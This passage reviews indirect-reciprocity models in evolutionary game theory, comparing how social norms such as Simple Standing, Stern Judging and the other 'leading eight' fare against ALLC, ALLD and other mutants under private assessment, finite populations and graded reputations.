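In a Simple Standing population, most people disapprove of the share μ who last refused to help someone well regarded, but approve of another share μ who last refused to help someone in that first group. An Image Scoring mutant looks only at the last act, so it refuses to help either group.

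The mutant saves about cμ by refusing to help people whose own refusal was justified. But residents consider these people good, so each such refusal damages the mutant's reputation, and the mutant loses about bμ in help. If we ignore terms in μ², residents do better than the mutant by (b − c)μ, which is always positive. The ignored terms matter more as errors become common, and they raise the lower limit from 1.13 at μ = 0.02 to 1.92 at μ = 0.1.

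Shunning is stable only in a narrow range because almost everyone has a bad reputation. Its followers help about as rarely as ALLB players, but they are slightly more likely to choose recipients whom others also consider good, which gives them a slightly better reputation. This advantage is so small that it outweighs the extra cost only when the benefit is large. When the benefit is larger still, Image Scoring mutants do better, because they reliably pick out the few people who helped last time, whose goodness is about twice the usual level. Both limits are roughly 1/(2μ), so at μ = 0.02 Shunning is stable only when the benefit is between about 25.6 and 26.1. In that range, people help each other only 2% of the time.

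### Extending the calculation to the leading eight

Six of the leading eight were out of reach of this method because they are third-order norms, under which observers also consider what they thought of the donor before the act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki dealt with them in their study of the leading eight, which appeared in 2024 under the title *Who is a leader in the leading eight?*

Let p be the recipient's goodness and r the donor's goodness before the act. Write R_XY for the chance that an observer approves of the act if they consider the recipient X and the donor Y. The donor's new goodness is then

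p·r·R_GG + p(1 − r)·R_GB + (1 − p)r·R_BG + (1 − p)(1 − r)·R_BB

with one set of R values for helping and another for refusing. Goodness now depends on two earlier values instead of one, so the short chain of classes that solved Simple Standing is no longer enough.

People's opinions of themselves also matter. Under L1 and L2, a donor who considers both the recipient and themselves bad should help, because helping restores the donor's good reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki therefore gave each person a second variable, *self-reputation*, which records whether they consider themselves good or bad. People judge their own acts by the same norm they apply to others, and they make errors in judging themselves too. People whom many others consider good also tend to consider themselves good, so the two variables are related.

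To find the long-run distribution, the researchers started with every combination of goodness and self-reputation equally common and applied the update repeatedly until the distribution stopped changing. The results nearly matched simulations of 501 people in which 3% of actions and 10% of judgements went wrong. The calculation takes no more work for a larger population, whereas the work of a simulation grows with the square of the population size.

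They then added rare mutants who always help (ALLC) or never do (ALLD). These mutants need no opinions at all. The leading eight fell into three types, which depend on how a norm judges people who help bad recipients:

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | How often residents help when assessment errors are rare | Outcome against ALLC and ALLD |
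|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | nearly always | stable for b/c from 1 to 2 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | nearly always | stable for b/c from 1 to 2 |
| L4 | good | bad | good | nearly always | stable for b/c from 1 to 2 |
| L7 | good | bad | bad | nearly always | stable for b/c from 1 to 2 |
| L2 | bad | good | bad | about 80% | stable over a wider range |
| L5 | bad | good | good | about 80% | stable over a wider range |
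| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | 50% | ALLD always invades |
| L8 | bad | bad | bad | at most 50% | ALLD invades unless b/c is very high |

The range from 1 to 2 applies in the limit of rare assessment errors and no implementation errors. For L8, "very high" means above roughly 5 to 10, which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki consider unrealistic.

L1, L3, L4 and L7 have the same limits because, ignoring smaller terms, their residents help each other at the same rate, 1 − 2μ, and help an ALLC mutant at the same rate, 1 − μ. But they help an ALLD mutant with probability μ under L7, 2μ under L1, and 3μ under L3 and L4. Defectors get the least help under L7 because a bad donor can't regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad person. This helped make L7 stable over the widest range of conditions when opinions were shared. It gives L7 no such advantage when opinions are private and errors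 are rare, because ALLC sets the upper limit and ALLC players seldom have a bad reputation to recover from.

### The trade-off in one judgement

Whether a norm lets disagreement spread and whether it exposes unconditional helpers both depend on how it judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Suppose Ana and Ben are both good, but Cleo mistakenly thinks Ben is bad. Ana helps Ben. Everyone else sees a good person help a good person and approves, while Cleo sees a good person help a bad one. If the norm approves of that too, Cleo agrees with the others about Ana, and her mistake about Ben doesn't spread. If the norm disapproves, Cleo alone thinks Ana is bad and will refuse to help her.

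Now suppose that Ben really has refused to help someone good, and everyone considers him bad. A follower of the norm refuses to help him and stays good, while an ALLC player helps him. If the norm counts this help as good, the ALLC player keeps an excellent reputation, and ALLC can spread when the benefit of receiving help is large enough. If the norm counts it as bad, residents sometimes withhold help from the ALLC player.

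In both cases, Cleo sees somebody help a person she considers bad. She can't tell whether she is mistaken or the donor is helping indiscriminately, so under her norm she has to judge both cases the same way. Approving of the donor keeps opinions aligned but lets ALLC players keep a good reputation, while disapproving gives them a bad one but lets errors spread.

The level of helping under Stern Judging depends heavily on how observers judge donors who help bad recipients. If observers approve when the donor is good, and nothing else changes, the rule becomes L4 and helping rises from 50% to nearly 100%. If they instead approve only when the donor is bad, the rule becomes L5 and helping rises to about 80%.

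Under L2 and L5, a disagreement can spread at first, but only to a limited extent. Once Cleo considers Ana bad, she will approve of Ana's next act of help, whoever receives it, because under both norms any help from a bad donor is good. Ana can win back everyone who thinks badly of her this way, but others who thought well of her may now consider her bad if they think the new recipient is bad. Helping stays near 80% even when assessment errors are rare.

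The payoff equations give a rough idea of what L2 and L5 gain in exchange. Suppose that residents have an average goodness of h, and ignore new errors. An ALLC mutant wins approval from everyone who considers the recipient good. Of those who consider the recipient bad, only people who already think badly of the mutant approve. The mutant's goodness H must therefore satisfy

H = h + (1 − h)(1 − H), which gives H = 1/(2 − h)

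With h = 0.8, H is 0.83. The mutant receives only slightly more help than the residents but always helps, so it can invade only if b/c exceeds 1 + 1/(1 − h), or about 6. An ALLD mutant receives help about 20% of the time under L5 and can invade if b/c is below about 1.3. Under L2 it receives almost none, so the lower limit is close to 1. The upper limit is sensitive to h and falls to 5 at h = 0.75, but this is still well above the limit of 2 for the more cooperative norms.

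At b = 3 and c = 1, L5 residents would earn about 1.6 and an ALLC mutant 1.5. Simple Standing residents with μ = 0.02 earn 1.92, but an ALLC mutant earns 1.94. The better norm for a group therefore depends on the benefit. If b/c is below 2, the group can have nearly full cooperation and still resist ALLC. At higher ratios, L2 and L5 resist ALLC but give up about a fifth of all possible help. Murase and Hilbe found a similar compromise among second-order rules when they had those who help a bad recipient judged at random.

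### Calling everyone good and helping everyone

The two studies seem to disagree about the upper limit of Simple Standing's stable range. In the study of 16 rules, it is 4.38 at μ = 0.1 and rises as errors become rarer. In the study of the leading eight, it approaches 2. Murase and Hilbe also obtain 2 and write that this reproduces both papers, but it matches the upper limit only in the study of the leading eight.

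The discrepancy comes from the mutants. ALLG players are meant to judge everyone good, but they make assessment errors, so with probability μ an ALLG player has a bad opinion of a recipient and refuses to help. Most onlookers disapprove of the refusal because most recipients are well regarded. ALLC players have no opinions and always help.

Their payoffs can be compared using the two papers' own payoff formulas, ignoring terms in μ². Simple Standing residents refuse about 2μ of the people they meet. Half of these refusals are mistakes that damage the donor's reputation, and the other half are refusals of people whom nearly everyone considers bad, which do no damage. ALLG players make the same mistakes but skip the justified refusals, while ALLC players do neither:

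| Strategy among Simple Standing residents | Mistaken refusals | Justified refusals | Help received | Payoff | Residents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | μ | μ | 1 − 2μ | (b − c)(1 − 2μ) | – |
| ALLG | μ | 0 | 1 − 2μ | b(1 − 2μ) − c(1 − μ) | cμ |
| ALLC | 0 | 0 | 1 − μ | b(1 − μ) − c | (2c − b)μ |

ALLG players give some extra help compared with residents but get no reputational benefit from it, so their payoff is lower by cμ, whatever the value of b. ALLC players give twice as much extra help, which lowers their payoff by 2cμ, but they also gain bμ by avoiding mistaken refusals. They therefore do better than residents when b is larger than 2c.

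To first order in μ, ALLG never invades. Including the μ² terms restores an upper limit on b/c, because they reduce the residents' lead over ALLG to about cμ − 4bμ², which is negative when b/c exceeds roughly 1/(4μ). This explains why the stable range in the study of 16 rules widens as errors become rarer. The full goodness distribution gives an upper limit of 13.7 at μ = 0.02 and reproduces the published 4.38 at μ = 0.1.

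For the running example of b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, residents earn 1.920, ALLG 1.905 and ALLC 1.940. Simple Standing therefore passes the test against all 15 other assessment rules but fails against ALLC, a mutant who ignores reputations. ALLC is easy to adopt because it requires no information about others, so there is little reason to exclude it from the mutants tested.

Combining the two lists of mutants gives a stricter test. The same goodness distribution gives these limits for Simple Standing:

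| Mutant | Residents earn more at μ = 0.02 if b/c is | Residents earn more at μ = 0.1 if b/c is |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | above 1.06 | above 1.44 |
| ALLB | above 1.06 | above 1.42 |
| Image Scoring | above 1.13 | above 1.92 |
| ALLC | below 2.01 | below 2.18 |
| ALLG | below 13.7 | below 4.38 |

Against the combined list of mutants, Simple Standing is stable for b/c from 1.13 to 2.01 at μ = 0.02, but only from 1.92 to 2.18 at μ = 0.1. More errors shrink the range by raising the lower limit, which is set by Image Scoring, a mutant that judges differently. The upper limit, set by ALLC, changes little. The two limits cross at an error rate slightly above 13%, and no stable range remains.

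Shunning is not stable against the longer list at either error rate. At μ = 0.1, a true ALLD player earns more than the residents whenever b/c is below about 10.4, which includes the whole range in which Shunning resists the other assessment rules. At μ = 0.02, ALLD invades whenever b/c is below about 50, again well above that range. ALLB is no longer stable either, because its followers occasionally help by mistake, and an ALLD mutant among them receives the same amount of help without ever giving any. Mutual refusal to help remains stable, but with ALLD as the stable strategy instead of ALLB.

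### What the two studies assume

Both studies assume that the whole population sees every act. Simple Standing depends on this, because observers who disagree return to agreement by seeing the same act. When Perret and colleagues included errors and let only a few people observe each act, Simple Standing lost to at least one of its challengers. No exact solution exists for audiences between these extremes. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki leave the leading eight under partial observation to later work, so their results don't show how large an audience L2 or L5 needs to keep its wider stable range.

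The payoffs also rest on the assumption that people interact for so long that their initial reputations no longer matter. This puts Stern Judging at a particular disadvantage because it can collapse slowly. If everyone starts out good and observers misjudge one act in 1,000, average goodness is still about 91% after each person has had 50 turns as donor. Refusing to help someone good would still draw wide disapproval then, so ALLD players would have poor reputations. Stern Judging might therefore work well in a group that breaks up after a few dozen rounds, though at the same error rate it would fail in one that lasts for thousands.

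Neither study tests every plausible mutant. The 2023 study has no mutants who use third-order rules, so it doesn't show whether L1, L4 or L7 could invade Simple Standing. The study of the leading eight has no mutants who judge differently, which makes the wide stable ranges of L2 and L5 less certain. For Simple Standing at μ = 0.1, adding Image Scoring to the mutants ALLC and ALLD raises the lower limit of the stable range from 1.44 to 1.92 and removes most of that range. Nobody has yet tested L2 and L5 this way. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki suggest testing the leading eight against one another, and note that the eight are a small sample of the 256 third-order rules.

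Another assumption is that the population is large enough for the strategy with the higher payoff to always spread. In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues simulated finite populations, where chance also affects which strategy takes over, and concluded that neither Simple Standing nor Stern Judging sustains cooperation under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their different conclusion about Simple Standing to the criteria used. They tested whether a rare mutant earns more than the residents, while Hilbe and colleagues tested how likely a mutant is to replace the residents entirely.

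## Mixed populations and chance in finite groups

An ESS test compares the payoff of a rare mutant with the payoff of the residents. If the mutant earns more, it starts to spread, but the test doesn't show whether it will replace the residents, coexist with them or let a third strategy invade. The test also leaves out chance. In a group of 50 people, a mutant with a slightly higher payoff usually dies out anyway, and one with a lower payoff occasionally takes over.

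### How shares change in a large population

*Replicator dynamics* describe what happens after an invasion if the population is so large that chance averages out. Each strategy's share changes at the rate

share × (strategy's payoff − average payoff in the population)

so strategies that earn more than the average spread and the others shrink. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, apply this to a mixture of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators. Let x, y and z be their shares, g_C, g_D and g_S their average goodness, and g the average goodness of the whole population. ALLC players help everybody and discriminators help only people they consider good, so the payoffs are

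ALLC: b(x + z·g_C) − c

ALLD: b(x + z·g_D)

discriminators: b(x + z·g_S) − c·g

People's reputations depend on the mix of strategies in the population. Theorists usually assume that reputations settle before this mix changes noticeably, either because people interact many times before they switch strategy, or because nobody can tell how well a strategy performs until its users' reputations have settled. For most norms, however, nobody had proved that reputations do settle.

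Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, closed this gap for Image Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and L7. They held the shares fixed and wrote one equation for each strategy's goodness. With private opinions, they added equations for how often two people both consider a third person good, because the donor acts on one opinion and the observer judges by another. They proved that each norm has exactly one stable resting point, whether opinions are public or private. (L7 has a second resting point where everybody is bad, but it is unstable, since any small share of good reputations grows.)

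The proof, which assumes an infinite population and continuous time, implies that each mixture has only one set of payoffs. Reputations may still take a long time to settle, as they do under Stern Judging when everyone watches and errors are rare.

### Simple Standing and ALLC together

At b = 3 and c = 1, ALLC can invade Simple Standing whether one person or everyone sees each act, but it does not take over completely in either case.

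Okada, Sasaki and Nakai simulated populations with private opinions in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (2017) and found that discriminators and ALLC players can coexist stably. In *A solution for private assessment in indirect reciprocity using solitary observation* (2018), they reported a stable mixture of Simple Standing users and ALLC players when only one person sees each act.

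The payoffs above show what holds such a mixture together. Without ALLD players, ALLC earns more than Simple Standing by

b·z·(g_C − g_S) − c(1 − g)

The first term is the extra help that ALLC players get because they never damage their reputation by refusing someone. The second is the cost that discriminators save by refusing people they consider bad. In a population made up almost entirely of Simple Standing users, with one observer per act and μ = 0.02, the first term is 0.315 and the second is 0.125, so ALLC spreads. As it does, fewer discriminators remain to reward a good reputation, and the first term shrinks towards zero. The second never falls below cμ, because observers' errors always lead discriminators to refuse somebody. At some point the two terms become equal and the shares stop changing.

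Under Simple Standing, ALLC players have goodness 1 − μ. Inserting this into the balance condition gives an average goodness of

g = 1 − μb/(b − c)

however many people watch each act. In the running example it is 0.97. The shares do depend on the audience. For one observer they follow from the private equations in the convergence paper, and for a full audience from the goodness classes described earlier:

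| Audience | Simple Standing users | ALLC players | How often people help | Payoff of both residents | Payoff of an ALLD mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% | 48% | 98.4% | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| One observer | 36% | 64% | 98.9% | 1.978 | 1.972 |

The invasion by ALLC therefore makes everyone better off. When everyone uses Simple Standing and there is one observer, people help each other only 87.5% of the time and earn 1.75.

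The two mixtures differ greatly in how well they resist ALLD. With one observer, the margin is only 0.006, for much the same reason that conditional helping alone is unstable under solitary observation. ALLC players and discriminators can earn the same only if helping someone the donor considers bad leaves the donor's expected payoff unchanged. But the donor's opinion of someone is almost independent of the observer's, so helping anyone else raises the payoff only slightly, and refusing everybody hardly lowers it. The small margin exists because the mixture contains two kinds of people with different reputations. Someone the donor considers bad is slightly more likely to be a Simple Standing user, and observers have a slightly lower opinion of Simple Standing users.

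Nobody has proved that this mixture resists every other mutant, and the payoff differences are small. By the same formulas, a mutant that ignores reputations and helps at a fixed rate earns between 1.972 and 1.978, slightly less than the residents. A mutant that helps everyone it considers good and half of those it considers bad earns exactly as much as the residents, so it can spread by drift.

Some mutants with other assessment rules do slightly better than the residents. At an error rate of 10%, the mixture contains equal numbers of Simple Standing users and ALLC players, and both earn 1.8500, while an Image Scoring mutant earns 1.8504. The mutant counts every refusal as bad, and only Simple Standing users refuse, so its bad opinions identify the less well-regarded group slightly more reliably. Strictly speaking, the mixture is therefore not stable against mutants who judge differently,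 although such a small advantage would take a very long time to matter.

### Fixation probability

In a finite population, a strategy that earns more is more likely to spread, but it can still die out by chance. The *fixation probability* of a mutant is the chance that its strategy, starting from one person, eventually replaces the resident strategy completely. If the two strategies always earn the same, this probability is 1/N in a population of N people, because each person's strategy is equally likely to be the one everybody ends up using. In a population of 50, that is 2%, and a mutant with a higher fixation probability does better than it would by chance alone.

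Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, used an imitation process to model these odds. A randomly chosen person compares payoffs with a random role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s(role model's payoff − own payoff)))

The strength of selection, s, determines how much payoffs count. At s = 0, people copy by coin toss. If a mutant always earns d more than the residents, its fixation probability is

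(1 − e^(−sd)) / (1 − e^(−sdN))

With s = 1 and N = 50, a mutant that always earns 0.1 more takes over 9.6% of the time, and one that earns 0.1 less takes over only 0.07% of the time. A mutant that earns 0.006 less still takes over 1.7% of the time, only slightly less often than one with no disadvantage. In a group of 50, the one-observer mixture's resistance to ALLD would therefore make very little difference to ALLD's chance of taking over.

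### The leading eight against ALLC and ALLD

Hilbe and colleagues let each of the leading eight compete separately with ALLC and ALLD. The population had 50 members, with b = 5, c = 1 and s = 1. The donor and recipient always knew what the donor had done, and everyone else saw it with 90% probability. Each person who saw an act had a 5% chance of misperceiving it, mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help. Such *perception errors* are milder than assessment errors under some rules. Under Simple Standing, for instance, misperceiving an act towards a bad recipient makes no difference, because the observer approves either way.

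New strategies appeared so rarely that each mutant either took over or died out before the next one arrived. The population therefore used a single strategy nearly all the time, and the fixation probabilities determine how long it spent with each. The second column of the table comes from a separate simulation, in which 30 users of the norm, 30 ALLC players and 30 ALLD players interacted without changing strategy:

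| Norm | How often its users consider ALLD players good | Time spent with the norm | Time spent with ALLC | Time spent with ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.5% | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2 | 10.1% | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 30.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 30.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 42.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
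| L7 | 5.0% | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

ALLD almost never replaces Simple Standing directly, with a fixation probability below 0.1%, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant. The more likely route is through ALLC. A single ALLC mutant replaces Simple Standing with probability 9.8%, and a single ALLD mutant then replaces ALLC with probability 66.8%, because ALLD players earn about 1.1 more than ALLC players at every stage of the takeover. Simple Standing can return only by spreading among defectors, which has a probability below 0.1%.

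Simple Standing struggles among defectors because it assigns a good reputation to anyone who refuses a bad recipient, even if the donor is bad too. ALLD players therefore gain good reputations by refusing one another. When almost everyone defects, a Simple Standing user considers about half of the defectors good and helps them without getting anything back. L4, L5 and L6 have the same weakness. Under L1, L2 and L7, a bad person who refuses another bad person stays bad, so these norms spread more easily among defectors. L1, for example, replaces ALLD with probability 4.3%, more than twice the neutral probability.

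L8's 50% reflects a tie with ALLD. L8 players come to consider everyone bad and stop helping, so they behave exactly like ALLD players, and each strategy replaces the other with the neutral probability of 2%. Perception errors can't restore helping, because L8 players judge a bad donor who faces a bad recipient as bad whatever the donor does. L7 players can get stuck in a similar way, but only if everyone starts out bad, which is an unstable resting point for L7.

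Although L2 dominates its contest, Hilbe and colleagues report that average helping there rarely exceeds 65%. In the L1 contest it can't exceed about 34% at the parameters in the table, because ALLD makes up the population the rest of the time. When they varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observing an act, only the contests with L1, L2 and L7 produced any lasting cooperation, and its level was typically below 70%. Helping was most common at intermediate benefits, because low benefits favour ALLD and high ones favour ALLC.

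L2 residents help each other less than residents of L1, Simple Standing, L4 or L7 do, because they are slower to repair disagreements. Schmid (2021) proves this difference in repair time in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. The proofs start with a population in which everyone approves of everyone else, except that one person considers one other person bad. They assume that everyone observes every act and nobody makes another error. Under Simple Standing, L1, L4 and L7, the number of interactions before everyone agrees again grows in proportion to the population size, N. Under L2 and L5, it grows like N log N, so when errors keep occurring, more new ones arise before the old ones are repaired.

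Under Stern Judging and L8, there is also a 1/N chance that universal approval never returns, because the person who started the disagreement and everybody else end up considering each other bad. A group of 50 that does recover takes about 175 interactions on average, or three to four turns as donor per person.

### Why Simple Standing looked worse in 2018

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the disagreement to the two criteria, stability and fixation, but the choice of benefit and mutants also matters. Hilbe and colleagues used b/c = 5, which is above the limit of 2 that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found for L1, L3, L4 and L7 when errors are rare, so ALLC can invade all four.

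This changes little when the assessment error rate is 5%. At that rate and with a full audience, Simple Standing's upper limit, calculated from the goodness distribution, is about 2.04 against ALLC and about 6.4 against ALLG, the mutant who judges everyone good but sometimes errs. A ratio of 5 is therefore within the range that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found when they tested only other assessment rules, but far above the limit when true ALLC players are included. In Hilbe and colleagues' invasion test, Simple Standing was also stable against a single ALLC or ALLD player in only a small part of the range of benefits and error rates they examined.

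The two criteria lead to different outcomes after the invasion. At b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, replicator dynamics with a full audience lead to a mixture of about 29% Simple Standing users and 71% ALLC players. Both earn 3.93, while an ALLD mutant would earn 3.71, so cooperation would continue in an infinite population. In a group of 50, the mixture has only about 14 Simple Standing users. Near the balance point they earn almost the same as ALLC players, so chance can easily remove them, and ALLD can then take over. This outcome is unavoidable if mutants are assumed to be very rare, because one strategy must always replace the other before a new one can appear.

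Simple Standing would also have done poorly at a benefit inside its stable range. At b/c = 1.5 and μ = 0.02, its users earn only 0.01 more than an ALLC mutant. That is enough to pass the ESS test, but in a group of 50, a mutant with a constant disadvantage of this size still has a 1.5% chance of taking over. ALLD would then have about a 64% chance of replacing ALLC, and Simple Standing would have little chance of returning. In the simulations, cooperation with Simple Standing stayed low at every benefit Hilbe and colleagues tried. Simple Standing can therefore persist in an infinite population that already uses it, but a small population that experiments with strategies for long enough spends nearly all its time defecting.

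### More frequent mutants and competing rules

Mixtures last longer if new strategies appear more often. Hilbe and colleagues repeated their simulations with people adopting a random strategy in 1% of updates instead of copying someone. L1, L2 and L7 then each coexisted with ALLC much of the time. Cooperation was highest when between 1% and 10% of updates were random, because ALLC no longer had time to eliminate the discriminators. ALLD could still invade the mixtures with L1 and L7 by chance. Populations with access to Simple Standing, L4, L5 or Stern Judging stayed close to universal defection.

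These contests include only one way of judging. For L1, L2 and L7, Hilbe and colleagues also calculated the payoffs of mutants who differ from the residents in a single judgement or action. L2 resists ALLD if b/c is above about 1.5 and ALLC if b/c is below about 5. Throughout that range, however, the residents earn less than a mutant that follows L2 except that it disapproves of a good donor who refuses a bad recipient. L2 is therefore not stable anywhere in that range in this setting once people can also judge differently. Finding out what happens after that mutant spreads would require simulating several assessment rules at once.

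Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2023), in *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior*, let norms compete in this way. They divide a population into groups, each with its own assessment rule, and people move to groups whose members earn more. A group that starts as a minority can absorb everybody else, especially if it uses Stern Judging. Members of a group hold the same opinions in this model, so they avoid the disagreements that ruin Stern Judging under fully private assessment. If people can't change groups, dividing them tends to undermine cooperation, unless they interact mostly within their own group.

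## Opinions with more than two grades

Nearly all the norms discussed so far sort people into good and bad, so a single slip can make observers refuse to help someone they fully trusted. With finer grades, a slip could lower someone's reputation a little without changing how others treat them. Whether this makes cooperation more stable depends on how strongly observers react to each act and on which mutants the residents face.

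### Help and reputation on a sliding scale

In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) let both help and reputation take any value from 0 to 1. A donor who helps at level y loses c·y, and the recipient gains b·y. An observer's new opinion of the donor depends on the observer's old opinion of the donor (x), the level of help (y) and the observer's opinion of the recipient (z).

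To carry over the leading eight, the researchers kept the original judgements wherever x, y and z are 0 or 1 and interpolated between them. Simple Standing becomes

new opinion of the donor = 1 − z(1 − y)

and the donor's level of help equals the donor's opinion of the recipient. Donors therefore lose standing in proportion to the help they withhold and to how well the observer thinks of the recipient. Someone who helps at level 0.6, when the observer rates the recipient 0.5, gets a rating of 0.8.

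The model tracks average changes in opinion. Everyone starts with a perfect reputation and helps fully, and the model treats errors only as a small disturbance of this state.

### How small doubts grow or fade

Call the gap between an opinion and 1 a doubt. Suppose that Ana helps Ben while Cleo watches, and all doubts are small. Under any of the leading eight, Cleo's new doubt about Ana is then roughly

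A_y × (help that Ana withholds) + A_z × (Cleo's doubt about Ben)

and Ana withholds B_y × (her own doubt about Ben). A_y and A_z are slopes of the assessment rule, and B_y is the slope of the action rule, all measured at full cooperation. The leading eight all have A_y = B_y = 1. They differ in A_z, which is 0 if a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good and 1 if that donor becomes bad.

If everyone has the same small doubt u about everyone else, one round of acts turns it into (1 + A_z)u. With A_z = 1, the doubt doubles, because it counts once when Ana gives less help and again when Cleo disapproves of helping someone she doubts. L2, L5, L6 and L8 are therefore unstable near full cooperation. This disapproval also separated these four from the nearly fully cooperative norms when opinions were only good or bad.

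With A_z = 0, the doubt stays the same size to first order, so its fate depends on smaller terms. Lee, Murase and Baek (2022), in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, calculated these terms and obtained

rate of change of u = q(A_z·u − k·u²)

where q is the chance that a given person sees an act, and everyone has one turn as donor per unit of time. The number k combines three features of a norm. For L1, L3, L4 and L7, excusing people who withhold help from a disreputable recipient contributes 1. L4 and L7 lose this again because they disapprove when one disreputable person helps another. L1 gains a further 1 because it tells disreputable people to help each other. So k is 2 for L1, 1 for Simple Standing and 0 for L4 and L7. It is also 0 for Image Scoring, which never excuses a refusal.

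The table applies the interpolated rules to a population in which every doubt is 0.0100. The last column comes from *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024), which started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Norm | Doubt after one fully observed round | Where opinions settle from random beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.0098 | 1 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 0.0099 | 1 |
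| L4 | just under 0.0100 | 1 |
| L7 | 0.0100 | no single value |
| L2 | 0.0196 | 0.65 |
| L5 | 0.0197 | 0.62 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 0.0198 | 0.50 |
| L8 | 0.0198 | 0 |

Under Simple Standing, opinions recover from doubt, but more slowly as the doubt shrinks. With a full audience, a doubt of 0.1 halves after each person has had about ten turns as donor, and a doubt of 0.01 after about a hundred. In the 2022 simulations, 50 people began with opinions between 0.9 and 1. Doubts died away under L1 and Simple Standing, persisted under L7 and Image Scoring, and grew under L2, L5, L6 and L8. They faded extremely slowly under L4, whose formula leaves only a restoring term of size u³.

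Slow recovery is a problem if errors keep occurring. Lee and colleagues estimate that if errors add doubt at a small rate ζ, doubts under Simple Standing settle near √(ζ/q). With a full audience and ζ = 0.0001, this level is 1%, a hundred times what errors add per round. Simple Standing followed the same square-root law when opinions were good or bad and only one person saw each act, because if everyone holds the same graded opinion h, the interpolated rule gives exactly the earlier equation for independent opinions, apart from the error terms. A continuous scale by itself therefore gives no extra protection against errors.

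Small doubts shrink when players react to them more weakly. Lee and colleagues (2021) also simulated a variant of Simple Standing with A_y = B_y = 0.9. In this variant, a donor with a small doubt about a recipient withholds help equal to 90% of that doubt, and observers lower their opinion of the donor by 90% of the help withheld. Each round therefore reduces the doubt to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its size. With ζ = 0.0001 and a full audience, doubts would settle at about 0.05% instead of 1%.

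### Mutants who differ slightly

The weaker reaction has a cost, because it also makes it cheaper to exploit others. Suppose that a mutant gives residents slightly less than full help, withholding a small amount η. This saves cη. Observers lower their opinion of the mutant by A_y·η, and later give it less help by B_y·A_y·η, which costs the mutant b·A_y·B_y·η. The mutant therefore does worse than the residents if

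b/c > 1/(A_y·B_y)

If observers also give weight to their previous opinion of the donor, with slope A_x, repeated shortfalls add up and the condition becomes b/c > (1 − A_x)/(A_y·B_y). Lee and colleagues obtained the same condition for mutants who judge slightly more harshly than the residents, because harsher judges also give less help.

The threshold is 1 for L1, Simple Standing, L4 and L7, so they repel such mutants in every donation game. It rises to about 1.23 for the variant with slopes of 0.9. Simulations of that variant, with mutants making up half of a population of 50, agreed with this figure when observers perceived acts correctly. Misperception raised the threshold, and gaps in observation could then shift it further. Without misperception, the share of people who saw each act affected only how quickly opinions settled.

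The first-order calculation fails for the leading eight when mutants make up a noticeable share of the population. It divides by a quantity that is zero for L1, L3, L4 and L7, so it predicts infinitely large doubts. Mun and Baek (2023) included second-order terms to find out how a small group of slightly harsher judges affects everyone's reputation.

In one case that Mun and Baek solved directly, Image Scoring eventually reduces every opinion in such a group to zero. The mutants rate everyone a little too low and help a little less, others respond by helping less, and nothing restores the lost reputations. Under Simple Standing, opinions settle at a positive level because people who withhold help from someone with a damaged reputation lose less standing for it. The three features that make up k also limit the damage from mutants. Mun and Baek explain this by noting that a mutant's deviation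 can look just like an error.

The estimated threshold stayed at b/c = 1. Mun and Baek checked this in simulations of norms ranging from Image Scoring to Simple Standing, with 50 people and one slightly harsher judge, and found thresholds close to 1 throughout. As they expected, their approximation failed for L2, L5, L6 and L8, because full cooperation is unstable under these norms even without mutants.

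### Local and global stability

ALLD differs greatly from a cooperative norm, so testing the norm against slight variations doesn't show whether it resists ALLD. Suppose observers respond fully to the first 20% of help that a donor withholds and ignore any further shortfall. An ALLD player then keeps a reputation of 0.8. If donors match their help to reputation, with b = 3 and c = 1, residents earn 2, a player who withholds 10% earns less, and an ALLD player earns 2.4. A norm can therefore be *locally* stable, resisting every close variant, without being *globally* stable.

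Simple Standing has no such gap when everyone starts with a perfect reputation. Its interpolated rule is a straight line, so a mutant who gives y gets a reputation of y and receives y in return. It earns (b − c)y, which is zero for ALLD. The local test's more important omission is ALLC. When all residents already help fully, an ALLC player behaves and earns the same as they do. Even Image Scoring passes the local test for this reason, although it loses to ALLC once errors lead residents to refuse to help some players. The upper limit of 2 on b/c for Simple Standing also depends on continuing errors, so the local test can't detect it.

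Lee and colleagues state that their condition doesn't establish evolutionary stability against every mutant. In their example, a population is divided between L1 and L8, and L1 does better only if it has the majority. They defend the local approach by arguing that social norms usually change in small steps, as spelling and vocabulary do. The condition can also rule out norms, because a norm that loses to its close variants can't pass a stricter test.

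### Numerical scores with a threshold

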